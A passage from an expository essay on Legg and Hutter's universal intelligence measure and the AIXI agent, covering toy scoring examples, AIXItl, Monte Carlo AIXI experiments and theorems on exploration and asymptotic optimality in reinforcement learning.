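The program for the second game has to specify the gun and the round, so it is longer. If it needs 10 more bits, the second game has 1/1,024 of the first game's weight, and the player who always says yes has the higher combined score. The cautious player would score higher only if the second game had more than a seventh of the first game's weight, which means being less than 3 bits more complex. In a third game, about as complex as the second, the man shoots players who say no in round 13, so knowing that such traps are possible gives the player no reason to prefer no.

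### Complexity and difficulty

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity. That might suggest giving complex environments more weight, but Legg and Hutter's measure gives them less. Part of the conflict disappears once we separate an environment's complexity from its difficulty, which depends on how complex its simplest good solution is.

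Legg and Hutter base each environment's weight on its complexity so that the measure rewards agents for using Occam's razor. An agent using the razor favours simpler hypotheses about its environment, regardless of how simple the best behaviour would be if they were true. The measure must therefore give more weight to environments that are simpler to describe.

Weights based only on difficulty would also have an infinite total. Infinitely many environments give the agent the maximum reward whatever it does, but show it different things, such as the digits of π or a recording of birdsong. These environments are all equally easy, because doing nothing is a perfect solution to each, so they would all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter's rule gives less weight to the environments with more elaborate displays, because their programs are longer.

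Simple environments can still be very difficult. A short program can produce large numbers and reward the agent for finding their factors, even though nobody knows a quick way to factorise large numbers on an ordinary computer. An agent that could do this would raise its score by a relatively large amount.

### A toy score and Deep Blue

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how specialists score. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the 10-bit environment and poorly in the other two. A learner does fairly well in the 2-bit and 4-bit environments and badly in the 10-bit one.

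| K | Weight | Specialist's value | Adds to score | Learner's value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.02500 | 0.75 | 0.18750 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.00625 | 0.6 | 0.03750 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 0.00020 |
| Total | | | 0.03223 | | 0.22520 |

The learner scores about 0.225 and the specialist about 0.032, a seventh as much. The specialist's perfect performance in the third environment adds less than 0.001 to its score. The specialist could gain as much by raising its value in the first environment from 0.1 to 0.104. With the same values, it would overtake the learner only if the third environment were almost as simple as the first.

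Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue only plays chess. They rank it below their simple table agent because it would miss even trivial regularities in the most basic environments.

The verdict is reasonable, but Legg and Hutter don't calculate either score. Deep Blue takes chess positions as input and produces chess moves. Before it could play the Two Coins Game, somebody would have to decide which moves count as which guesses, and Deep Blue might then guess well or badly by luck. It would also get the maximum reward in any environment that gives every agent the maximum. Its score is therefore probably low but not zero, close to that of an agent that ignores its history.

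The same reasoning could lower the score of a human being. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. They are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, though this is difficult to know without experiments.

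### One environment instead of infinitely many

Υ can also be understood as an agent's expected reward in a single environment. At the start, this environment picks one of the computable environments at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and behaves like it from then on. The agent isn't told which one was picked. Leike and Hutter describe an agent's intelligence as its value in this universal mixture. Alexander and colleagues prove more generally that, for any measure that averages performance across environments and meets certain technical conditions, there is one environment in which every agent's expected total reward equals its score. The reward and the score are equal only if the weights add up to 1. If the weights add up to less, the two differ by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of agents.

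In the toy example the weights add up to about 0.313. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probabilities for the mixture, which behaves like the first environment 79.8 per cent of the time, the second 19.9 per cent and the third 0.3 per cent. The learner's expected reward in the mixture is about 0.72, and the specialist's is about 0.10.

A mixture can also be written as an ordinary environment, without a secret choice at the start. Suppose a mixture has two equally likely environments, one that rewards only left and one that rewards only right. Before the first action, each action has a 1/2 chance of earning a reward. If the agent chooses left and is rewarded, left is certain to be rewarded from then on. In general, the mixture averages the predictions of its component environments and gives more weight to those that have fitted the history best.

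On this reading, the agent with the highest possible Υ, AIXI, is the one with the highest expected reward in the universal mixture. But nobody can run the mixture exactly, because its probabilities depend on K.

The mixture also makes it easier to see how little we can infer from a score about any one task. An agent's Υ is an average, and it restricts the agent's value in a particular environment only if that environment has a large weight. The specialist's score of 0.032 means that its value in the first toy environment is at most about 0.13, because a higher value there would produce a higher score. But the same score is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 in the third environment. The learner's score is 0.088 below the maximum of 0.313. Even if the whole shortfall came from the first environment, the learner's value there would be about 0.65. Its values in the other two environments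 could be anything from 0 to 1.

Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high Υ must perform well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. A high Υ doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular complex task. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score, so an agent could lose every game and still score extremely close to AIXI.

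### A definition, not a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they see the formula as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it has no significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern that the tests cannot detect.

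Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define a concept in the strongest and cleanest way, and then look for better tests of it, than to define it by the tests themselves. If a random sequence were defined as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could design a sequence that follows a regular pattern and still passes, and it would be random by definition. The digits of π, for example, pass the usual statistical tests even though a short program can print them.

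Legg and Hutter see a similar danger in definitions of intelligence based on existing tests. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed calling an agent intelligent exactly when it does extremely well on every recognised intelligence test for people. Legg and Hutter reply that a computer could do well using a collection of separate programs, such as one for number sequences and another for patterns of shapes, and be almost useless at anything else. Nobody makes this objection to testing people, because we can safely assume that a person is not a collection of such programs.

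The comparison with randomness supports keeping the definition separate from the tests, but it doesn't show that this particular definition is right. Several definitions of a random sequence turn out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they capture the concept. Legg and Hutter's case for Υ rests instead on their informal definition and the choices they made in turning it into a formula.

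## AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter described it in 2000, before he and Legg devised their formula. AIXI keeps every program that could have produced its history, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers have built limited versions of it.

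### The equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice in one line. Let e stand for a percept, which is an observation together with its reward. In cycle t, AIXI takes this action:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters in round brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over, and "arg max" means the action for which the rest of the expression is largest. The last cycle the agent takes into account is m. In the final sum, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum includes only programs that output exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ.

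In steps, AIXI does the following:

1. It gives every possible program the actions it has taken so far, and discards the program if the output differs anywhere from what it actually observed and earned.
2. It gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more.
3. For every sequence of actions and percepts that could follow, it adds up the weights of the programs that would produce that sequence, and multiplies the sum by the reward the sequence contains.
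4. It works backwards from the last cycle, averaging over the percepts it might receive and choosing the best of the actions it could take.
5. It takes the best current action, receives a percept, and starts again.

The programs are deterministic, but the equation also covers environments with randomness. A program for a game with a fair coin can include a list of the first n tosses. The list makes the program about n bits longer, which multiplies its weight by about 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that a fair coin produces that list. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent equation that sums over probabilistic environments and weights each according to its Kolmogorov complexity.

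Veness and colleagues call the sum over programs "learning" and the alternating maximums and sums "planning". As AIXI's history grows, fewer programs match it, and those that do have a larger share of the total weight. AIXI learns in this way and has no separate learning routine.

### The left/right pair with unequal weights

Suppose there are only two environments, A, where left always earns the reward, and B, where right does. As before, the k-th action can earn 2⁻ᵏ. Let A's program be one bit shorter than B's, so that A has a weight of 2/3 and B has 1/3. AIXI compares its two possible first actions:

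| First action | Reward | Probability | Environment must be | Best total from later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |
| Left | 0 | 1/3 | B | 1/2 |
| Right | 0 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |
| Right | 1/2 | 1/3 | B | 1/2 |

Choosing left first is worth 2/3 × (1/2 + 1/2) + 1/3 × (0 + 1/2) = 5/6. Choosing right first is worth 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/2) + 2/3 × (0 + 1/2) = 2/3, so AIXI chooses left first. The reward, or its absence, shows AIXI which environment it is in, and it chooses correctly from then on.

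The maximums and averages alternate because the agent sees its first reward before it chooses its second action. If it had to fix all its actions in advance, the best plan would be to choose left every time, which is worth only 2/3. The agent gains the extra 1/6 by being able to react. AIXI includes this gain from learning in its plans before it acts.

One reward is enough here because neither environment involves chance. Suppose instead that the correct choice earns the reward 80 per cent of the time and the wrong choice 20 per cent. If AIXI chooses left and gets a reward, A's weight rises from 2/3 to 8/9. If it gets nothing, A's weight falls to 1/3. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the observed result in that environment, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

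Veness and colleagues adapt a proof by Hutter that limits how wrong AIXI's predictions can be. The error in each cycle is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible percepts and the true probabilities. Over the agent's whole life, the expected total error is at most K(μ) × ln 2. For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, this limit is about 69, so the expected average error over a million cycles is less than 0.0001. But the result covers only predictions about actions that AIXI takes. AIXI can remain wrong about the actions it avoids, which is one reason why it may never learn to act well.

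### Why no agent scores higher

An agent's Υ is its expected reward in the universal mixture, up to a constant factor. AIXI plans with this same mixture and always takes the action with the highest expected total of later rewards. An agent with a higher Υ would have to choose, after at least one history, an action with a higher expected total than AIXI's choice, so no such agent exists. Legg and Hutter therefore define the upper limit of universal intelligence as AIXI's score.

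This makes AIXI the best agent on average, but not in every environment. In the example above, AIXI earns 1 in environment A but only 1/2 in B, where an agent that always chose right would earn 1.

The argument also requires AIXI and the measure to use the same reference machine. If AIXI used a machine on which B's program was the shorter one by one bit, it would try right first. It would then score 2/3 under the original weights, less than the 5/6 scored by an agent that tries left first and switches if left fails.

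For AIXI to maximise Υ, the two must also cover the same environments and count the same rewards. The equation above stops counting rewards at cycle m and includes every program, whereas Υ counts rewards forever and includes only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. So the agent that maximises Υ is, strictly, a version of AIXI adapted to Υ's environments and rewards. There is a different AIXI for each choice of reference machine and each way of weighing early reward against late reward.

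### Is the definition circular?

Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an earlier "intelligence order relation", which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score therefore follows from the measure's design and is not a discovery about AIXI.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines one agent as at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected later reward in the universal mixture is at least as high. AIXI ranks at the top because it maximises this quantity after every history. But the relation leaves many pairs of agents unranked. In the example above, always choosing left has an expected reward of 2/3 at the start, and always choosing right has 1/3. After a history in which left has failed once, continuing with left has an expected later reward of 0, while choosing right from then on has 1/2. Neither agent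 is better after every history, so the relation does not rank them. Υ uses only the expected reward from the start, so it gives each agent a number and ranks always choosing left higher.

The definition isn't strictly circular, because the formula for Υ refers to environments, program lengths and rewards, and never to AIXI or intelligence. Still, AIXI's top score is no evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that Υ measures intelligence. For any agent that maximises something, such as the number of chess games it wins, we could define a measure that ranks it highest.

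In 2003, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and that proving his order relation to be a reliable measure of intelligence would establish this. Such a proof would need an independent account of what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter later offered one, based on definitions from psychologists and others. They already had the formula when they published this account, so they may have favoured steps that led to the formula. That is a reason to check each step but not to reject the argument, since people can find a good argument for a formula after they have the formula.

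Theorems about AIXI that don't mention Υ could also help. Legg and Hutter cite one by which AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can, and conclude that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful. The theorem gives this conclusion limited support. Hutter explains that such results cover a restricted class of environments in which some agent eventually does well everywhere, and apply to an agent that averages over that class alone, so each class has its own agent. No agent, including AIXI, can eventually do well in every computable environment. Besides, little follows from a theorem about AIXI for an agent that scores slightly lower.

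Hutter also suggests regarding AIXI as optimal by construction. He compares it with the problem of choosing between slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. The traditional solution assumes that every possible chance is equally likely and maximises expected winnings. Many people call this solution optimal, although it depends on that assumption. AIXI is optimal in the same sense if we accept the universal prior, so on this view the case for AIXI depends on whether the prior's weights are reasonable.

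### Exploration without a bonus

Many learning programs receive an artificial bonus for trying something new. AIXI doesn't need one, because its expected total reward already includes whatever its discoveries would let it earn later.

Suppose we add a third action, "look", to the left/right pair with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Looking reveals the environment but earns nothing, so its expected total reward is 1/2, which is all that remains after the first round. AIXI chooses left, with an expected total reward of 5/6, because left reveals just as much and may also earn a reward in the first round.

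Information is worth paying for in the Tiger problem, one of the tests that Veness and colleagues used. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10, and opening the one with the tiger costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and gives a report on the tiger's position that is correct 85 per cent of the time. (Negative rewards are not a difficulty, because one can add a constant to all of them.) For an agent that knows these rules, the calculation is as follows:

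| Reports heard, all agreeing | Chance of choosing the right door | Expected reward for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45.0 |
| One | 85% | −6.5 |
| Two | 97% | 6.7 |
| Three | 99.5% | 9.4 |

If the game is played only once, the agent should listen until one door leads by three reports, after which listening again would lower its expected reward. If the game repeats and the agent is maximising reward per cycle, it should open a door at a lead of two, because listening also delays the next game. The value of a report therefore depends on what else the agent could do with its time.

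*From AGI to ASI* contrasts AIXI's exploration with bonuses that reward observations simply for being novel or unpredictable. An agent with such a bonus may keep watching something useless because it cannot predict what it will see. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough.

### AIXI with limits on time and length

AIXI, like K, is incomputable, because no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Hutter points out that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. However, we could never be sure that it had settled, and the process would be far too slow to use.

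Looking ahead would be impractical even if the weights were known. In the version of tic-tac-toe that Veness and colleagues used, an agent has 9 possible actions and 19,683 possible observations in each cycle. This gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences over nine cycles, ignoring rewards. An agent that knew the rules could discard most of these sequences immediately, but AIXI starts without knowing the rules.

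Hutter's own response was AIXItl, an agent that competes with every program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

AIXItl follows the program that gives the highest estimate of its own expected reward, so a program could be chosen just by overestimating. To prevent this, AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward in the universal mixture. It finds these proofs before it starts by checking every string of a chosen length. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as every admitted program, according to a version of his order relation that compares the programs' estimates.

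This result is weaker than it first appears, because AIXItl would rank an excellent program low if the program could not produce a high estimate of its own future reward. It would exclude a program if no sufficiently short proof showed that the program never overestimates that reward. Hutter also notes that AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle, so one program may have to continue a strategy that another began, which he compares to taking over somebody else's game of chess.

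AIXItl also needs too much computation to be practical. Each cycle takes about 2ˡ × t steps, so even if programs are limited to 100 bits, AIXItl might have to run 10³⁰ of them before every action. The initial search for proofs would usually take even longer.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced its learning and planning with faster methods and tested the result on small games and puzzles.

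The agent learns with an extended form of Context Tree Weighting, an algorithm that predicts each bit in a string from the bits just before it. Each of the algorithm's models is a tree that groups histories by their most recent bits and makes a separate prediction for each group. If a group's next bit has been 1 on b occasions and 0 on a occasions, the estimated probability of another 1 is (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). After three 1s and one 0, this is 0.7. The algorithm averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, giving larger trees less weight. There are enormously many trees, but a shortcut makes the time per bit proportional to the maximum depth. The agent thus keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity, but considers only environments it can predict from a limited stretch of recent history.

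To plan, the agent randomly samples possible futures from its model, typically 500 per decision during training, rather than going through all of them. It concentrates on actions that led to high reward in earlier samples. With unlimited samples, its estimates would converge to those of a full search. Methods that rely on random samples are usually called "Monte Carlo" methods.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine environments, including two mazes, two versions of Tiger, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man with limited vision. The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison. With enough practice and search, it came close to optimal play in every environment except Pac-Man, for which nobody knows the optimal strategy. This took 5,000 cycles of experience in the simplest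 maze and 5 million in the poker game. Its average reward in Tiger was 1.12 per cycle. A strategy of opening a door once one side leads by two reports should average about 1.08, and the difference could easily be luck over the test's 5,000 cycles.

In Pac-Man, which has about 10⁶⁰ possible situations, the agent learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

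Veness and colleagues tested how much careful planning contributed by giving the same learned model to a simpler planner, which still looked ahead but assumed that it would act at random after its next action. This made little or no difference in most environments. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down and must stand up before it can open a door. There the full planner averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle and the simpler one −0.97. Veness and colleagues think their other tests depended more on an accurate model than on plans with several steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that high reward can require planning, but the support comes mainly from one environment designed to require it.

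The agent also differed from AIXI in how it explored. Calculating the value of information properly would have required looking too far ahead, so Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random some of the time. In Tiger, this was 99 per cent of the time at first and about 36 per cent after 10,000 cycles. They also chose the search depth, the length of history and the amount of random exploration separately for each environment. So the tests show that one general method can learn quite different small games, with some tuning by its designers. Veness and colleagues did not expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

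### AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors are mostly researchers at Google DeepMind and include Legg and Hutter, places machines on a continuum of intelligence that ends with AIXI. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AIXI lies beyond both, and computable systems can only approach it.

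The paper uses the Legg-Hutter measure as a guide and calculates no scores for actual systems. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so it should be compared with the method used to train a language model. To be compared with the trained model, AIXI would first need the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to score higher only as the tests widen towards all computable environments.

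The paper also suggests that large language models may approximate part of AIXI. During training, such a model predicts the next piece of text and receives a penalty, called log-loss, that is larger when it gave less probability to the text that came next. A model with lower log-loss can be used to compress the text into fewer bits. AIXI's predictor is in effect an ideal compressor, because it gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data. On this view, training a larger model on more varied text brings it closer to universal prediction. Matching AIXI's design would then require adding explicit planning, such as a search through possible actions.

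*From AGI to ASI* takes this as some support for the conjecture that current methods can go a long way towards general intelligence, but says the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. The argument is stronger for prediction than for action, because AIXI predicts the results of its own actions, while a model trained on text mostly sees the results of other people's. The paper notes that watching others is not always enough for learning to make decisions. It leaves open whether further training by reward, or software that lets models search and plan, can make up for this. It also says that today's models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

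The paper also concedes several shortcomings in the theory. Algorithms that approach AIXI exist, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. More practical versions, such as the one by Veness and colleagues, have not led to methods that scale, and the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

Another problem is that AIXI plans only with computable environments but is not itself computable. It therefore cannot represent an environment that contains AIXI, so it cannot reason correctly about itself as part of the world or about another AIXI that it meets. *From AGI to ASI* reports that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses both problems with a class of environments that can include other universal agents.

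The paper also accepts that average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to be useful in ours. One remedy is to restrict the measure to tasks of human interest, but that would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. A milder one is to choose a reference machine on which the programs for relevant environments are short. Theorists often treat this choice as unimportant, but *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that it may matter in practice.

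## Why the highest-scoring agent may never learn its environment

AIXI explores only when exploring increases its expected reward, so it may never learn a fact that would have doubled its reward.

Suppose an agent is in either a generous environment or a barren one, and can stay or jump. Staying gives half the maximum reward in every cycle and doesn't reveal which environment the agent is in. Jumping is irreversible. From then on, the agent gets the maximum reward in the generous environment and no reward in the barren one. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the generous environment. The maximum reward in cycle k is 2⁻ᵏ, so the maximum total is 1.

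| Agent | Total if generous (0.4) | Total if barren (0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Jumps at once | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Knows the environment beforehand | 1 | 1/2 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises expected reward stays. Staying reveals nothing, so the agent faces the same choice with the same probabilities in the next cycle and stays again. It never finds out which environment it is in. If it is in the generous one, it earns half of what it could have earned.

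The agent stays because it cannot undo a jump. If it could go back to staying after an unsuccessful jump, jumping in the first cycle would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.55, and it would jump. It would also jump, even with no way back, if it gave the generous environment a probability of 0.6.

Legg and Hutter claim that a successful agent must learn the structure of its environment. This claim already had to be limited to structure that affects reward. It needs a further restriction because the agent with the highest average never learns the result of jumping, even though that result affects reward a great deal.

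### Acting well in the long run

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it acts as well as an agent that knew the true environment. Theorists measure this by the agent's shortfall, which is the difference between the reward it can expect from now on and the reward the best possible agent could expect if it took over with the same history. They usually discount later rewards and rescale both figures in every cycle so that the maximum is always 1. Otherwise every shortfall would shrink to zero simply because little reward was left.

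There are several versions of the property:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: the shortfall tends to zero with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average shortfall over all cycles so far tends to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected shortfall in cycle t tends to zero as t grows.
- Self-optimisation: the shortfall tends to zero after every history, including histories that the agent's own choices would never produce.

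*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that separates strong from weak asymptotic optimality. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. An agent pulls the wrong lever in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes only 20 mistakes in a million cycles. It is weakly optimal, because mistakes take up a vanishing share of its time. It isn't strongly optimal, because the mistakes never stop, and at each one its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value (0.05 if γ is 0.95).

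All these versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so they don't penalise it for earlier mistakes that it can't undo. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) acknowledges this problem and treats it as unavoidable wherever an agent can make permanent mistakes. After a jump in the barren environment, no action earns anything, so the agent is doing as well as any agent could. The agent that jumps at once is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, although its average is only 0.4. The agent that always stays has a higher average, but in the generous environment it falls short by 1/2 forever.

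### Hutter's theorem and its condition

The best-known positive result is in Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The paper considers an agent that averages the predictions of the environments in a limited class and maximises expected reward, as AIXI does for all computable environments. Hutter proved that this agent is self-optimising for the class if any agent is.

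The proof compares the averaging agent with a self-optimising agent. The averaging agent has the highest average value, so its average shortfall cannot exceed the self-optimising agent's, which tends to zero. The averaging agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most its average shortfall divided by the weight it gives that environment. For example, if the average shortfall is 0.001 and the weight is 0.1, the shortfall in the true environment is at most 0.01. With probability 1, the weight does not tend to zero as evidence comes in, so this bound, and therefore the shortfall in the true environment, tends to zero.

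The theorem is useful only for classes that have a self-optimising agent. Hutter's main example is a class of environments with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and where some way of acting keeps returning the agent to every state. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake. If it runs for m cycles, it can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them and then follow the plan that looks best from the data it has collected. Over a million cycles, it would explore for about 10,000 and lose an average on the order of 0.01 per cycle. If rewards are discounted, the result also requires a horizon that grows without limit, which a fixed discount factor γ does not provide.

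No agent is self-optimising for the stay/jump pair. After a long history of staying, no choice brings the shortfall to zero in both environments, because jumping leaves a shortfall of 1/2 in the barren environment and staying leaves a shortfall of 1/2 in the generous one. The agent that jumps immediately is strongly asymptotically optimal only because it never has such a history.

Legg and Hutter claim that AIXI becomes optimal wherever a general agent can, which is a broader version of this theorem. If the claim applied to each environment separately, AIXI would become optimal in all of them, since a designer can always build an agent for a single known environment. But AIXI averages over all computable environments, which include pairs like stay/jump, so the theorem's condition isn't met.

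### How AIXI stops exploring

In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he showed that no agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior has this property, and his key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper by Orseau for the general result that such agents are not asymptotically optimal.

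An agent can stop exploring even when its environment contains no traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming and 1/4 to the second action already giving 1. Its discount factor is γ = 0.9.

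Trying the uncertain action immediately is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has to explore at first. Suppose it tries again in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever produce a reward is now 1 in 103. Another attempt would give up about 0.05 in reward and could gain at most about 0.005 on average, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to produce a reward in cycle 1,000, the agent will keep receiving half the available reward forever, and its average shortfall will tend to 1/2.

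The agent's reasoning is correct, since its probabilities are right for what it knows and each further attempt is a bad bet. *AIXI*'s predictions converge on the truth only for the actions it takes, and it has stopped taking the one it needs to learn about. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, contrasts them with learners that only watch. With enough data, those learners can overcome any bias in their prior. An agent that chooses its own actions also chooses which data it sees, and a badly chosen prior can make it avoid far more than one action.

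### What any agent can achieve

AIXI's failure might just mean that some other agent does better. Lattimore and Hutter studied this possibility for computable environments without randomness and found three limits.

No deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, at least for any computable discount. In an environment where "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing down many times in a row. A second environment can be identical up to that point, but make down pay 1 forever after a long enough later run of down. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it acts the same way and never makes that run. It earns at most 1/2 when at least 3/4 was available.

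If the agent is also computable, it cannot even be weakly optimal. As with the table agent, an environment can run the agent's own program and reward only the actions the agent doesn't take, so the agent never gets any reward.

The remaining limit depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter show that if an agent weights the reward in cycle k by 1/(k(k+1)), it cannot be weakly optimal, even if it is incomputable. This weighting makes the agent's horizon grow with its age, as does the 1/i² discount that Legg and Hutter once found appealing. Some discoveries may therefore require a period of exploration as long as the agent's life so far. If the agent repeated such periods forever, it would spend too large a share of its time exploring.

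With a fixed γ, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all the environments in the class and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. In cycle t it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. In a million cycles this gives about 14 bursts and roughly 100 random actions (using natural logarithms), so the agent loses almost no reward to exploration in the long run. But the bursts never stop, and they keep getting longer. If the agent is losing reward because it assumes the wrong environment, one of them will eventually happen to follow the better plan and expose the error.

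This result doesn't carry over to Υ. Lattimore and Hutter note that if a limit on total reward replaces discounting, as in the 2007 measure, they lose the positive result but keep all the negative ones. The likely reason is that the horizon then depends on the environment, and in some environments it is too far ahead.

### Drawing an environment at random

Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines. Their agent assigns the same probabilities to environments as an agent like AIXI, but it draws one environment at random according to them, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the stay/jump pair, it has a 40 per cent chance of jumping at each draw. After ten draws, the chance that it has not yet jumped is 0.6 per cent.

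This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, including the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have a best plan that also works well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others overstate the available reward, and the agent discovers this when it draws one and acts on it. The rest understate the available reward, and they lose probability whenever a good plan earns more than they predicted.

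Even this agent can do badly in total, because asymptotic optimality does not count permanent losses. A stricter standard uses regret, the undiscounted reward an agent has lost compared with the best agent that knew the environment from the start. An agent meets this standard if its regret is sublinear, meaning that regret per cycle tends to zero. Suppose that in the barren environment staying earns an undiscounted reward of 1/2 per cycle and jumping earns 0. An agent that jumps at once then has a regret of 500 after 1,000 cycles, and its regret per cycle stays at 1/2.

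Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret when the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that acts as badly as possible for t cycles, then switches to the best plan, can expect almost as much reward from then on as if it had followed that plan throughout. The difference must tend to zero as t grows. The proof also requires a discount that is always positive, never increases, and has a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. A fixed γ meets these conditions, but its horizon is so short that few environments count as recoverable. The discount e^(−√t)/√t works better because its horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age.

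Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because it keeps giving up reward to check possibilities that turn out to be false. Leike and colleagues left open whether any agent that uses randomness could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent called Inq is, if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, its chance of exploring tends to zero. By the time it rarely explores, it accurately predicts even the results of plans it isn't following.

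In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved a slightly weaker property for an agent that predicts its future rewards directly. The agent's shortfall eventually stays below any small limit chosen in advance, provided its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards its behaviour produces. It explores at random at a fixed rate, which is one reason its shortfall need not reach zero. Unlike the agent in Hutter's theorem, it is not necessarily self-optimising.

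### The price of trying everything

These agents avoid AIXI's permanent ignorance because they never rule out another experiment. Cohen and colleagues prove that this continual openness to experimenting eventually ruins them. They show that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment that doesn't offer close to the maximum reward for ever, then every event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

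The event Cohen and colleagues have in mind is the agent's destruction. It becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. They call this incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world, because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost a great deal of ordinary ability. They accept that a chess program with no way to destroy itself isn't incapacitated.

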